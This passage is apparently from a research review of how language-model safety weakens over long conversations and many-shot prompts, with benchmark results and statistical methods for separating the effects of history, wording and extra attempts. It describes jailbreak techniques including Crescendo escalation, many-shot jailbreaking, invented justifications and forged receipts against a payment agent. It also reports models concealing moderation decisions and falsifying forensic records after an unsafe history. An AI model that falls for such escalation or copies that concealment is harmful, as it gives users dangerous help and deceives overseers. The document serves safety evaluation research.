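The classifier is another source of doubt because it may label borderline medical information differently from a physician. Salmani and Lewis also warn that the increasingly hostile context may influence a classifier that reads the whole conversation. If it labels a vague reply unsafe at turn 40 but would have passed the same reply at turn 1, part of the decline comes from the classifier. Scoring each turn without the earlier conversation can test for this. Salmani and Lewis mention this comparison as an initial check and leave other classifiers and human labels to future work.

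Salmani and Lewis also had the classifier label the simulated user's messages, to check whether the model's replies got worse because the user's messages became more harmful. In the long conversations, the share of safe user messages generally rose, and it was near or above 50% for much of the time after depth 30 to 40, yet the model's replies continued to get worse. If the model reacted only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer too. Salmani and Lewis therefore suspect that the earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies still in the context encourage further compliance.

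They acknowledge a weakness in this argument. The classifier can mark the user's messages as safe even when the harmful aim hasn't changed. For example, "Can you be more specific?" contains nothing unsafe, but a user who sends it after a partial answer about doses is requesting the rest. The simulated user may also have drifted from its role, as the one in ADVERSA did after about 15 turns. That could explain why its messages became safer, but it would make the worsening replies harder to explain.

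### Escalation over three turns

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on escalating Japanese-language conversations about medical ethics. The researchers started from 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association, on subjects such as informed consent and end-of-life care. Five language models wrote questions that would violate each guideline, and the researchers kept the 1,935 that at least two of five other models refused to answer. Language models then turned these questions into conversations that start harmlessly and become harmful step by step.

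The test set has 2,345 three-turn conversations. The user's messages are fixed in advance and are the same for every model, but each conversation also includes the model's own earlier replies. Each reply's score is the average of ratings by two language models, on a scale from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Across all models, the median score was about 9.5 for the first reply, 6.5 for the second and 5.5 for the third.

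Much of this decline may be unrelated to the history. The first message is harmless, so almost any model should score well on it, and the later messages would be harder to handle safely even on their own. Measuring the effect of the history, which is the second bracket in the equation above, requires comparing the model's score on the final question in the conversation with its score on the same question asked alone.

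Scores also varied widely around the median. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9.0 at all three turns, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini stayed between 8.0 and 9.0. Three models with additional medical training fell below 4.0 by the third turn. That training seems to be part of the cause, since Qwen3-32B, a general model, averaged 6.40, while a version with further medical training averaged 4.85. Liu and colleagues suggest that specialised training may weaken a model's earlier safety training.

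The scale reserves scores of 1 and 2 for replies that don't refuse at all and provide dangerous or unethical content, so a low score is not always a complete failure. Most of the commercial models avoided scores of 1 and 2 at every turn in more than 85% of conversations, while the six medical models did so in only 14% to 36%.

The median score fell by three points after the first turn but by only one after the second. The second drop is smaller than the average difference of 1.5 points between the automated scores and those of human annotators, who checked 327 replies. Random errors cancel out over thousands of replies, but a judge that scores later turns more strictly would lower the scores even if the replies were no worse. Liu and colleagues stopped at three turns, partly because 74% of the conversations they had generated ended or reached their aim by then. They didn't test whether a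 fourth or fifth turn would lower the scores further.

Safety sometimes recovers later in a conversation. In Jamil and Schmitt's scripted medical conversations, the share of unsafe replies fell between the second and third turns. This may mean that the model became more cautious, or only that the third question was easier.

### When the user explains the request

A persistent user may have a legitimate purpose that the first message left out. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, April 2026) studies such users with a benchmark of 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that they are taking a marketing course. A model that never changes its answer fails this user, so developers would want models to reverse some refusals.

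The researchers fixed the simulated user's moves in advance, and a language model worded each move to fit the conversation. In one condition, the user explained the purpose at least once, asked again in light of it, or turned to a related harmless question. In the other, which is close to pure persistence, the user only objected, rephrased the request or wrote something empty such as "I see, okay." Zheng and colleagues describe the conversations as 4 to 12 turns long, which is two to six turns by the count used here, with an average of four model replies.

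GPT-5.2 scored the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5, with 4 or above counting as harmful. Each conversation received the score of its most harmful reply. When the user explained the purpose, all 14 models tested gave a harmful reply in more conversations than they had at the first turn. The table shows six of these models.

| Model | Harmful first reply (%) | Harmful reply at any turn, with explanations (%) |
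|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.3 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.4 | 65.0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B were almost level at the first turn and finished 42 points apart. Part of the rise in every row is automatic, because a model that replies several times has more chances to produce a harmful reply. The conversations without explanations had the same range of lengths, so they are a useful comparison. Their average harm score rose by 0.2 to 1.8 points, depending on the model, compared with 0.6 to 2.4 points when the user gave explanations, and the rise was smaller without explanations for every model. In these short conversations, a new reason therefore changed the answers more than repetition did.

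The model's next reply scored 0.32 points above its average for harm when the user only explained the purpose of the request, and 0.84 points above when the user also asked again. Objections made replies less useful but no less harmful.

These results may help explain the much steeper decline in Salmani and Lewis's tests. Their simulated user could write anything, including invented reasons, and a model can't tell a false reason from a true one by its wording. Some of the decline they attribute to persistence may therefore come from new information, true or invented. The requests also differed, because Zheng and colleagues chose ones that could be read as harmless.

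### A first refusal as a guide to later safety

Zheng and colleagues also sorted the conversations by how much of the harmless information the user needed was in the first reply. They called a reply with none of it a hard refusal. Conversations that began with a hard refusal and later included explanations ended with about the same average harm score as those that began with a more helpful reply, between 3.0 and 3.3. The researchers conclude that refusing at the first turn gave no lasting safety advantage.

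In a regression in the same paper, the harm score of the first reply did predict the score of the whole conversation. This is compatible with the sorting result because the sorting depends on how useful the first reply was, while the regression depends on how harmful it was. A reply can be useless to a marketing student but still help an impersonator. The regression result also comes partly from the scoring method. Each conversation keeps its highest score, so one that starts with a harmful reply will score badly whatever comes next.

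Scoring each conversation by its worst reply also means that no curve can recover. A model that makes a harmful concession at turn two and refuses firmly from turn three onwards gets the same score as one that remains harmful. This measure suits a developer who wants to know whether dangerous information ever reached the user, but it does not show whether models become cautious again. The finding that hard refusals and helpful replies lead to similar scores therefore applies only to the worst reply in each conversation.

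Zheng and colleagues also tested stating the purpose in the first message, with the request. GPT-5.4's average harm score was 1.4 for the request alone, 1.6 for the request with its purpose, and 2.7 for conversations in which the purpose came later. Information may have a larger effect when it arrives over several turns, but the gap overstates any such effect because the first two averages use the score of a single reply, while the third uses the highest score among several replies.

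### Later turns that get worse through refusals

A conversation can also deteriorate because the model refuses more. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, May 2026) presents a benchmark that tested 13 models with a simulated child aged 7 to 11. It has 100 scenarios, each with a goal for the child. In one, the child has heard older students use an unfamiliar phrase and asks innocent questions that gradually escalate, pushing the model towards an explanation unsuitable for that age.

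Each conversation had five turns, and Gemma-4-31B played the child. Models sometimes refuse to write a child's questions on such subjects, so the researchers suppressed a pattern in Gemma's internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusals. A check of 500 messages then found no refusals. Human annotators rated 70% of a sample of the questions as clearly childlike and 4% as not childlike.

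A judge scored every reply from 1 to 5 on content safety, suitability for the child's age, emotional support, moral guidance and boundary-setting. The average of the five was the reply's quality score. A bare refusal could score well on content safety and still score poorly overall.

The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's quality scores over the five turns. Quality declined most steeply for Qwen-3-8B, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.2-3B. The lines were nearly flat for stronger models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the unmodified Gemma-4-31B. Telling the models the child's age raised their scores but didn't significantly change the rate of decline.

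Arif and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to generic refusals and a loss of emotional support, particularly in the Llama models. They did not find a general increase in harmful content. A test that measured only the refusal rate could have made these models look safer at later turns, even though they were giving a worried child less help.

They also report a peak drop, which is the first score minus the lowest of the next four. The largest was 0.959 points. This measure tends to exaggerate decline, because even if a model's scores varied at random around a constant level, the lowest of the next four would be below the first about four times in five. The fitted line is a better measure of a trend because random variation is as likely to tilt it up as down.

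Both this test and Salmani and Lewis's included Llama-3.2-3B. It gave more unsafe replies as the conversation went on when the user was a persistent adversary. When the user was a curious child, the quality of its replies fell, and the main problem in its model family was unhelpful refusals. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different requests and judges, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that long conversations simply make models less likely to refuse.

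### What developers publish

None of these four studies tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Both companies run their own multi-turn tests but publish results that are much less detailed than a safe-response rate for every turn.

In October 2025, two months after admitting that safeguards can weaken in long exchanges, OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability on a new set of long conversations. It chose conversations in which models were likely to fail, so the failure rate in ordinary use could well be lower. OpenAI also wrote that its October model's safety "holds up better over long conversations" in which users ask for instructions for self-harm. It didn't say in its written account how many turns make a conversation long, or how the failure rate changes from one turn to the next.

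In May 2026, OpenAI reported that an update had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates. If these are relative improvements, a gain of 50% could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests measured whether the model recognises that earlier messages have changed the meaning of a later request, and a model could do this well but still give in to a persistent user.

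OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safety against the number of attempts an attacker makes, not the number of turns in a conversation. Automated attackers converse with the model over several turns and adapt their strategy to its replies. For a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public product. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that differed from those in its training.

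Such a curve falls even when the model is equally robust in every attempt, so its fall doesn't show that safety weakens during a conversation. In its description of the test, OpenAI doesn't state how many turns one attempt can last.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model's multi-turn behaviour as in line with that of Claude Opus 4.8, except that Opus 5's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted in conversations about reducing the harm from a risky activity. Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in a new set of multi-turn tests on election integrity. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. An outside test that leaves out this system prompt may therefore underestimate how safe the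 model is in the chat service.

For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests to keep up with new forms of adversarial behaviour and found overall performance comparable to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such updates keep the tests relevant but make results harder to compare over time. For example, *Section 8*, a page of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 94% of the model's responses in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm were appropriate, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. It links the improvement to updated graders, so it is unclear how much of the 30-point gain came from the model.

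The notes list only one such rate for each of ten risk categories, which doesn't show where in the conversation the failures occur. If 94% is an average over ten turns, the model could have failed 6% of the time at every turn, or responded appropriately at the first nine turns and failed 60% of the time at the tenth.

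## Whether earlier turns matter or only the extra attempts

A user who gets an unsafe answer at turn ten has had ten replies, while a user who asks once has had one. By then they may also have found a more effective way to ask, and the model's input contains nine earlier turns. Comparisons between single messages and conversations often change all three at once. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), the single message stated the whole harmful aim, while a simulated user pursued the same aim over several turns in the conversations. All three models were much more harmful in the conversations, but the comparison can't show why.

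### Three explanations for late failures

The simplest explanation is that the user had more attempts, since a model's replies vary by chance. If that is the only cause, the rate of unsafe replies stays the same from turn to turn, and ten one-message conversations produce as many failures as one ten-turn conversation.

Alternatively, the last message may be more effective than the first, perhaps because the user has learned from the model's replies which wording works. If so, that message should work equally well at the start of a new conversation.

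The history itself may also change the answer. If so, the same last message gets a different rate of unsafe replies with the earlier turns than without them.

Researchers can separate these explanations by sending the messages again in fresh conversations. Suppose a conversation has user messages q₁ to q_T, and F is the chance that at least one reply is unsafe. Let p(q) be the chance of an unsafe reply to q in a new conversation. If researchers send the first message T times, each time in a new conversation, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is

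F_same = 1 − (1 − p(q₁))^T.

If they instead send each of the T messages once, again in separate conversations, it is

F_each = 1 − (1 − p(q₁))(1 − p(q₂)) … (1 − p(q_T)).

Multiplying is justified here, unlike within a single conversation, because separate conversations share no history. The rise from one message to a whole conversation then splits into three parts:

F − p(q₁) = [F_same − p(q₁)] + [F_each − F_same] + [F − F_each].

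The brackets measure, from left to right, the effects of the extra attempts, the change of wording and the history. Suppose five messages get unsafe replies 10%, 12%, 15%, 18% and 20% of the time when each is sent alone, and 70% of the five-turn conversations contain an unsafe reply. F_same is then 41% and F_each is 56%. Of the 60-point rise from 10% to 70%, 31 points come from the extra attempts, 15 from the wording and 14 from the history.

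For the fresh-tries control, researchers have to calculate each request's chance of getting an unsafe reply over several tries before averaging across requests. If half the requests never get an unsafe reply and the other half get one 20% of the time, the average rate per try is 10%. Five tries would then succeed for 34% of the requests, not the 41% calculated from that average. Researchers must also sample the model's replies with some randomness, or every try will give the same answer. Some follow-ups mean little when sent alone, so the history bracket would also include the effect of earlier turns giving them their meaning.

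### What extra attempts can account for

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models for behaviour such as flattery, claims to have human feelings and encouragement of emotional dependence. They used 969 opening messages and 229 real conversations of two to five turns. At each turn, the model received the real text up to that point and wrote its own reply. A conversation counted as a violation if any of the model's replies contained one. All 15 models tested in both settings had violations in a larger share of conversations than of opening messages. The researchers note that this is partly because each conversation included several replies.

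Extra replies alone could explain the whole increase for the best models. Grok 4.7 violated 13.8% of checks on opening messages and 20.1% in conversations. If each reply independently had a 13.8% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in two replies would be 1 − 0.862² = 25.7%, which is more than the observed 20.1%. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 19.2% and 24.0%, and the same calculation gives 34.7%. This doesn't rule out an effect from the history, because the conversations were not a random sample. Huang and colleagues chose conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had no violations and a later reply did, so the first messages may have been easier than average and the later ones harder.

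The same reasoning gives a rough test for larger gaps. If a single try produces a failure with probability p, the number of fresh tries needed to reach a failure rate F is

n = ln(1 − F) / ln(1 − p).

If some requests are harder than others, the true number is higher, so this is the most favourable calculation for the attempts explanation.

In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental health counselling conversations, attack success rates fell sharply when the researchers removed multi-turn interaction. Success rates also fell substantially without the automated search for varied attacks, which suggests that the amount of searching mattered too.

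In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, extra training meant to interrupt harmful output by altering the model's internal activity. In earlier research, single-message attacks had succeeded against this model 3.8% of the time on average. Automated escalating conversations succeeded 54.2% of the time.

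*Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) measured how often models broke custom rules of behaviour, both in single messages and in conversations with an adaptive attacker. It counted a rule as broken if any of five attack strategies succeeded.

| Test and model | Single message (%) | Conversation (%) | Fresh tries needed to match (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MHSafeEval*, GPT-3.5 | 50.4 | 97.8 | 5 |
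| *MHSafeEval*, Llama 3.1 | 14.5 | 91.6 | 16 |
| *MHSafeEval*, Gemini 2.5 | 16.0 | 98.0 | 22 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 3.8 | 54.2 | 20 |
| *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, Llama-3.3-70B | 1.8 | 38.0 | 26 |
| *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, GPT-4o | 0.2 | 25.1 | over 100 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues take the gap between a 3.8% attack success rate on single prompts and 54.2% in conversations as a sign that circuit breakers don't carry over well to conversations. But they allowed up to ten turns and ten withdrawn messages in each conversation, or about 20 replies, and 20 independent tries at 3.8% would also succeed at least once 54% of the time. An automated attacker can easily make that many attempts. The close match is partly luck, because the two figures come from different requests and judges, and many conversations probably ended before using all their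 attempts. Still, the gap by itself is weak evidence that the history mattered.

GPT-4o's result in *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* is much harder to attribute to repeated attempts. In what the paper calls simple multi-turn conversations, GPT-4o broke 0.1% of the rules, compared with 0.2% for single messages. Only one of the six models, Llama-3.1-8B, did noticeably worse in the simple conversations, with 7.9% compared with 3.9%. The sharp rise came when an attacker adapted to the replies, which points towards the attacker's wording as the cause, though an adaptive attacker also creates a different history.

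Attack budgets also affect comparisons between multi-turn attacks. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, found that limits on turns, retries and restarts substantially changed both the success rates and the ranking of the attacks. Even for a single attack, repeated attempts raise the measured success rate. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, ran their automated Crescendo attack ten times on each of 50 requests to GPT-4. On average, 56.2% of runs succeeded, but the attack succeeded at least once on 98% of the requests.

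A large average effect can also come from a handful of similar attacks. *APort Vault* (2026) tested how often an AI agent that authorises payments carried out an attacker's payment. Across the seven attack categories reported for the middle difficulty levels, attacks succeeded in 10 of 38,204 single-turn outcomes and 130 of 36,436 multi-turn outcomes, a roughly fourteenfold difference in rate. But 112 of the 130 multi-turn successes came from one category, in which one group of sessions relied on forged receipts. Without that category, the difference was about twofold, with 9 single-turn successes and 18 multi-turn successes. The paper warns against generalising from one domain and recommends reporting each technique separately.

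At the highest difficulty level, where the prompt told the agent to call its tool, 51.6% of the multi-turn outcomes were successes on the first turn. Counting these as multi-turn failures would wrongly attribute them to conversation history, since there were no earlier turns.

### The same message with and without earlier turns

The most direct way to test whether earlier turns matter is to keep the last message the same and remove what came before it. Russinovich and colleagues did this on a small scale with Llama-2-70B, using a mild example about profanity. The model tended to start refusals with one word and compliant replies with another, so they measured the probability of each first word instead of collecting replies.

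The model had a 36.2% probability of complying with one of the messages when it was sent alone, and a 99.99% probability when the same message followed a more general question on the subject and the model's answer to it. The earlier turns explain the difference in this example. Better wording and extra attempts can't, because the message was identical and each figure is the probability for a single reply.

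The wording of the last message still mattered. After the full history, the model had a 99.9% chance of complying when that message referred back to the earlier text, but less than a 1% chance when it named its subject outright. The history therefore had a large effect with the first wording and almost none with the second, so no single figure describes its effect.

Russinovich and colleagues also gave the model its own previous answer one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance generally rose as they added sentences, although a sentence acknowledging that the subject was controversial could interrupt the rise. When they left out the most influential sentence, the probability still rose to about 100%, so the model seems to have responded to the answer as a whole rather than to a single sentence.

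The evidence comes from one harmless example on a 2023 model, and a reply that starts agreeably can still turn into a refusal. The history also matters less in practice than the two percentages suggest. It made compliance nearly certain on the first try, but a user who sent the message alone, at 36.2% per try, would have an 89% chance of at least one compliant reply after five tries and a 99% chance after ten.

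Yang and colleagues' invented refusals and acceptances, which changed compliance with identical security questions, provide similar evidence from newer models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues took five successful Crescendo conversations and, for each one, fed the model the same harmful final answer with different numbers of the preceding turns. They examined the model's internal activity as it processed the answer, using classifiers trained on single-message examples. These classifiers could tell harmful from harmless text by this activity with more than 99% accuracy. When more earlier turns were included, the classifiers generally labelled less of the answer as harmful. The amount often dropped sharply as soon as one earlier turn was present, though not in an example about firearms.

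Since the model wrote nothing new, extra attempts could not have caused the change. The result held for both the original Llama-3-8B and the version with circuit breakers. It was nearly the same when the researchers put the whole conversation into one user message, so it seems to matter little whether the earlier replies appear to be the model's own. When they prevented the model from drawing on those replies, more of the answer looked harmful in some conversations, but little changed in others.

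The experiment did not measure refusal rates, and it included only attacks that had succeeded. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that their classifiers may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness between single messages and conversations. The results show that earlier turns change how the model processes an answer, which may be one reason for lower refusal rates.

Explicit refusals earlier in a conversation can also make later refusals more likely, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They argue that many failures in conversations come from how the context develops over successive turns. But their test procedure also retries when a reply becomes safer, so its overall success rate doesn't measure the effect of the history alone.

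*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found a similar tendency in two-turn tests of whether agents follow regulations. When the user asked them to double-check, agents that had followed the rule in their first answer generally followed it again 80–100% of the time, and those that had broken it often corrected themselves. GLM models did the opposite, repeating violations and abandoning correct answers. Agents that had first followed the rule despite pressure from the user were also more likely to keep following it than agents that had followed it without pressure.

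That last finding could mean that resisting pressure once makes a model firmer. It could also come from selection, because the cases in which a model resists pressure at the first turn are probably those in which it was already strongly inclined to follow the rule. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving the model the same first answer in both conditions and changing only the user's message before it.

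### Safer messages and less safe replies

The safe-response rate falls as conversations get longer in Salmani and Lewis's study, and extra attempts can't explain the fall. The rate at each depth is calculated from one reply per conversation. Extra attempts would therefore raise the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, but they would not lower the rate at a given depth.

The simulated user's increasingly safe messages are weaker evidence against the wording explanation. At one point, Salmani and Lewis write that the decline is "not caused by increasingly unsafe or effective adversarial prompts". Their results support the claim about unsafe prompts but not the claim about effective ones, because a message that the classifier labels safe can still be very effective.

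Sending the late messages alone would not show whether the earlier turns matter, because many of these messages mean little without the earlier text. Researchers could rewrite each one as a complete request, but the Llama-2 example shows that spelling out a request can itself reduce compliance. They would therefore need to test the rewritten message both alone and at the end of the original conversation. Only the difference between the two compliance rates would measure the effect of the history. Salmani and Lewis suggest two mechanisms, uneven attention to different parts of a long text and a tendency to go along with the user, but say their experiment can't establish either.

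### How much of the conversation is needed

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, studied how much of a successful attack conversation is needed once the user's messages are known. They removed messages from the start, sent the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation and let the model write new replies. They looked for the shortest run of final messages that reached about the same attack score as the full conversation. Dividing the length of that run by the original number of messages gives a ratio of 1 if the whole sequence is necessary and 0.2 if the last of five messages is enough.

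The average ratio was 0.51 over 111 successful five-turn conversations, or about 2.6 of the five messages. For two-turn conversations, it was 0.73 with one attack method and 0.68 with another. Since the ratio can only be 0.5 or 1 with two messages, these averages mean the last message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases. Wei and colleagues also tried to recover the highest score reached in conversations that never fully succeeded, and the ratio was usually below 1 there too.

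So the full history is often unnecessary, and in many short conversations the last message works without any of it. With an average of 2.6 messages, the history could still have some effect in the longer conversations. Wei and colleagues also point out that the attacker may have needed the removed turns to find the later messages. If so, the earlier turns helped the attacker more than they changed the model, as expected under the wording explanation.

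The replays have their own weakness, because each new set of replies is another attempt. Suppose the length of the history made no difference and each replay had a 35% chance of reaching the original score. Researchers replay the last message, then the last two, and so on, stopping at the first success and counting all five messages if the shorter replays fail. They would count an average of about 2.5 of the five messages, a ratio of 0.51. This is only an illustration, but it shows that chance alone can produce the ratio Wei and colleagues found. Repeating each replay many times and comparing success rates at each length would remove the problem.

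The main figure covers only successful attacks of at most five turns. This sample over-represents conversations that succeeded partly by luck. The result also doesn't show whether turn 40 of a longer conversation depends on the 39 turns before it.

*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) also changed the structure of conversations, but with ordinary users who had no harmful aim. In one of its 195 cases, a user cuts raw chicken on a board and later wants to prepare vegetables on it, without saying that they have washed it. A model has to connect the two uses of the board to notice the danger. In the main test, the model answered three or four fixed messages per case in order, many with photographs, and any unsafe guidance made the whole case count as unsafe.

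When Deng and colleagues combined all the messages and photographs into a single request, the model had only one chance to fail. The share of safe cases rose for seven of the 16 models and fell for nine, whereas nearly every model should have become safer if extra attempts were the main cause of failures. The changes ranged from a gain of 6.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to a loss of 10.8 for MiMo-V2.6-Flash, and several were small enough to be random variation. Combining the messages also removed the model's own earlier replies, which may have contained useful warnings, and made the request longer. These changes could have offset some of the benefit of fewer chances to fail.

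### Varying history, wording and attempts separately

Each of the main comparisons excludes a different explanation, and only within its own setting.

| Comparison | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues, same message with and without an earlier turn | Attempts and wording, in one example | How often the history has this effect |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, same answer after more or fewer turns | Attempts, as a cause of the change in internal activity | Whether the change lowers refusal rates |
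| Salmani and Lewis, replies compared with user messages | Attempts, and messages that look more harmful | Messages that look harmless but work better |
| Wei and colleagues, later messages replayed | A need for the full history in every successful attack | How far chance shortened the sequences |
| Deng and colleagues, all messages in one request | Attempts as the sole cause, unless combining the messages did harm of its own | How the earlier information affects the answer |

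A crossed experiment could measure the effects of wording, conversation history and repeated attempts on the same requests. Each request would need two versions that make sense on their own, a plain opening version and the one the user had reached by the last turn. Researchers would test each version with no history, after the real conversation, and after an unrelated conversation of the same length, which makes six conditions. If they collected ten independent replies per request in each condition, the share of all replies that were unsafe would give the rate for one try, and the share of requests with at least one unsafe reply would give the rate for ten.

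Comparing the two versions without a history would measure the effect of wording. Comparing the same version with and without the real conversation would measure the effect of the history, and substituting the unrelated conversation would show how much of that effect comes from length alone. Suppose the opening version gets unsafe replies 10% of the time without a history and 15% after the real conversation, while the final version gets them 20% of the time without a history and 50% after the real conversation. The change in wording alone adds 10 points and the history alone adds 5, but together they add 40, so the other 25 come from the combination. The Llama-2 example suggests that such combinations may be common, in which case researchers should publish the separate rates rather than only one figure for the history.

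The choice of conversations would also affect the results. If researchers used only conversations in which an attack had succeeded, they would be selecting combinations of history and wording that had already worked once, sometimes by chance. They could avoid this by choosing conversations before seeing the outcomes.

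## Many example dialogues in one prompt

A prompt full of example dialogues is simpler to study than a conversation because the model replies only once and the request can stay identical while the number of examples grows.

### Learning from examples

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by patterns in its input, without further training. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, give the example of a prompt that lists English words with their French translations. When another English word follows, the model translates it, even without an instruction to do so. Researchers first demonstrated this ability in GPT-3, and it also improves summaries, arithmetic and performance on tasks that are new to the model. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same, so the effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in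 the input.

In-context learning can also work against safety training. In the sedative case, safety training makes the model more likely to send the user to a doctor, while 100 example questions with direct answers make it more likely to give a dose. Which response it gives depends partly on the number of examples.

### From one example to 205

Earlier researchers had tried this with a few example dialogues. In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues increased the number to hundreds in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. This had become possible because the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. They mostly tested Claude 2.0, using harmful requests, yes/no questions about personality traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that the assistant in the examples answered with insults.

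A classifier decided whether each reply to a harmful request was a refusal. It agreed with about 98% of 2,000 labels the researchers assigned by hand. The table gives the share of harmful replies in each category of request.

| Shots | Violence and hate (%) | Deception (%) | Discrimination (%) | Illegal or regulated goods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
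| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The differences in the first two rows are smaller than the classifier's error rate of about 2%, so they mean little. A test that stopped at eight examples would have shown almost perfect refusal. Beyond that, the rates of harmful responses rose in every category and were still rising at 205 examples, when the prompt was almost 70,000 tokens long.

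Anil and colleagues' summary, that the attack doesn't work at all with five shots and works consistently with 256, is only a rough guide because the number needed varied with the type of request. At 205 shots, Claude 2.0 still refused most requests about violence and hate. The attack's success rate for insults passed 50% at around eight shots, but took 256 to pass 90%. The insults may have come sooner because the questions were harmless and safety training had given the model no reason to refuse them.

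A separate part of the team repeated the test with its own code on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public dataset. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of them, compared with an average of 46% across the four categories above. The best attack that HarmBench's developers had tried on Claude 2.0 had succeeded on 2%.

The personality test also covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. With about 128 shots, all five models gave the psychopathic answer almost every time. These results are weaker evidence of danger than the results on harmful requests, because a "yes" or "no" gives nobody dangerous information. But they do show that the effect wasn't specific to one developer's training.

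### Newer models

All five of those models date from 2023. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 gave no harmful answers when it was shown no harmful examples, and generally gave harmful answers more often as the number of examples rose.

*History Anchors* (2026) tested how current models make decisions after reading a record of invented past actions. When those actions were unsafe and an instruction told the model to stay consistent with them, every model that had behaved safely without the history made almost entirely unsafe decisions. Some models concealed moderation decisions or falsified forensic records. One or two unsafe actions were enough to cause the change in the strongest models. The same instruction had no effect after a harmless history, so the change depended on the history's content. The comparison does not show how much effect an unsafe history would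 have without the instruction.

Both results involve a handful of examples. They show that recent models can still pick up unsafe behaviour from their input, but they don't show whether these models' failure rates over hundreds of examples resemble those of Claude 2.0.

### A power law for harmful answers

Counting harmful replies gives a poor picture of the first few shots, because almost every reply is a refusal. To detect smaller changes, Anil and colleagues took harmful answers written in advance and calculated how likely the model was to produce each one, word for word. The results followed the equation

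−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C·n^(−α) + K.

P is the probability of the prepared harmful answer after n shots. The minus sign makes the logarithm of this probability non-negative, and a smaller value means that the answer is more likely. E is the average over many requests and sets of examples. K is the level that the curve approaches as n grows, C is its height above that level at one shot, and α determines how quickly it falls.

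If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(−E[log P]) = log C − α log n,

which is a straight line with slope −α. For this reason, researchers often refer to C as the intercept and α as the slope or exponent.

As an invented example, suppose the harmful answer is a single word that is equally likely for every request, with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0.

| Shots | Negative log-probability | Probability of the harmful answer |
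|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 0.35% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2.0 | 14% |
| 64 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

The harmful answer becomes ten times as likely when the prompt contains two example dialogues instead of one. But a researcher who sampled 100 replies at each setting would probably see no harmful answers and report a 100% refusal rate for both. The log-probability shows the change because it can be measured without the rare answer appearing in a sample.

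The equation can also give the number of shots needed to reach a chosen level τ. With K = 0, it is

n = (C/τ)^(1/α).

For τ = 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%, the example needs 8² = 64 shots. If safety training doubles C to 16, the number rises to 16² = 256. If training instead halves α to 0.25, it rises to 8⁴ = 4,096.

This difference matters for models with long context windows. The longest prompts in the tests on harmful requests used about 340 tokens per example, so a window of one million tokens would hold roughly 2,900 such examples. In the invented case, 256 examples would fit easily and 4,096 would not. To raise the threshold above 2,900 through C alone, training would have to make C almost seven times as large. A higher K would limit how likely the harmful answer can become. With K = 5, its typical probability could not exceed 0.7%, no matter how many examples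 the prompt contained.

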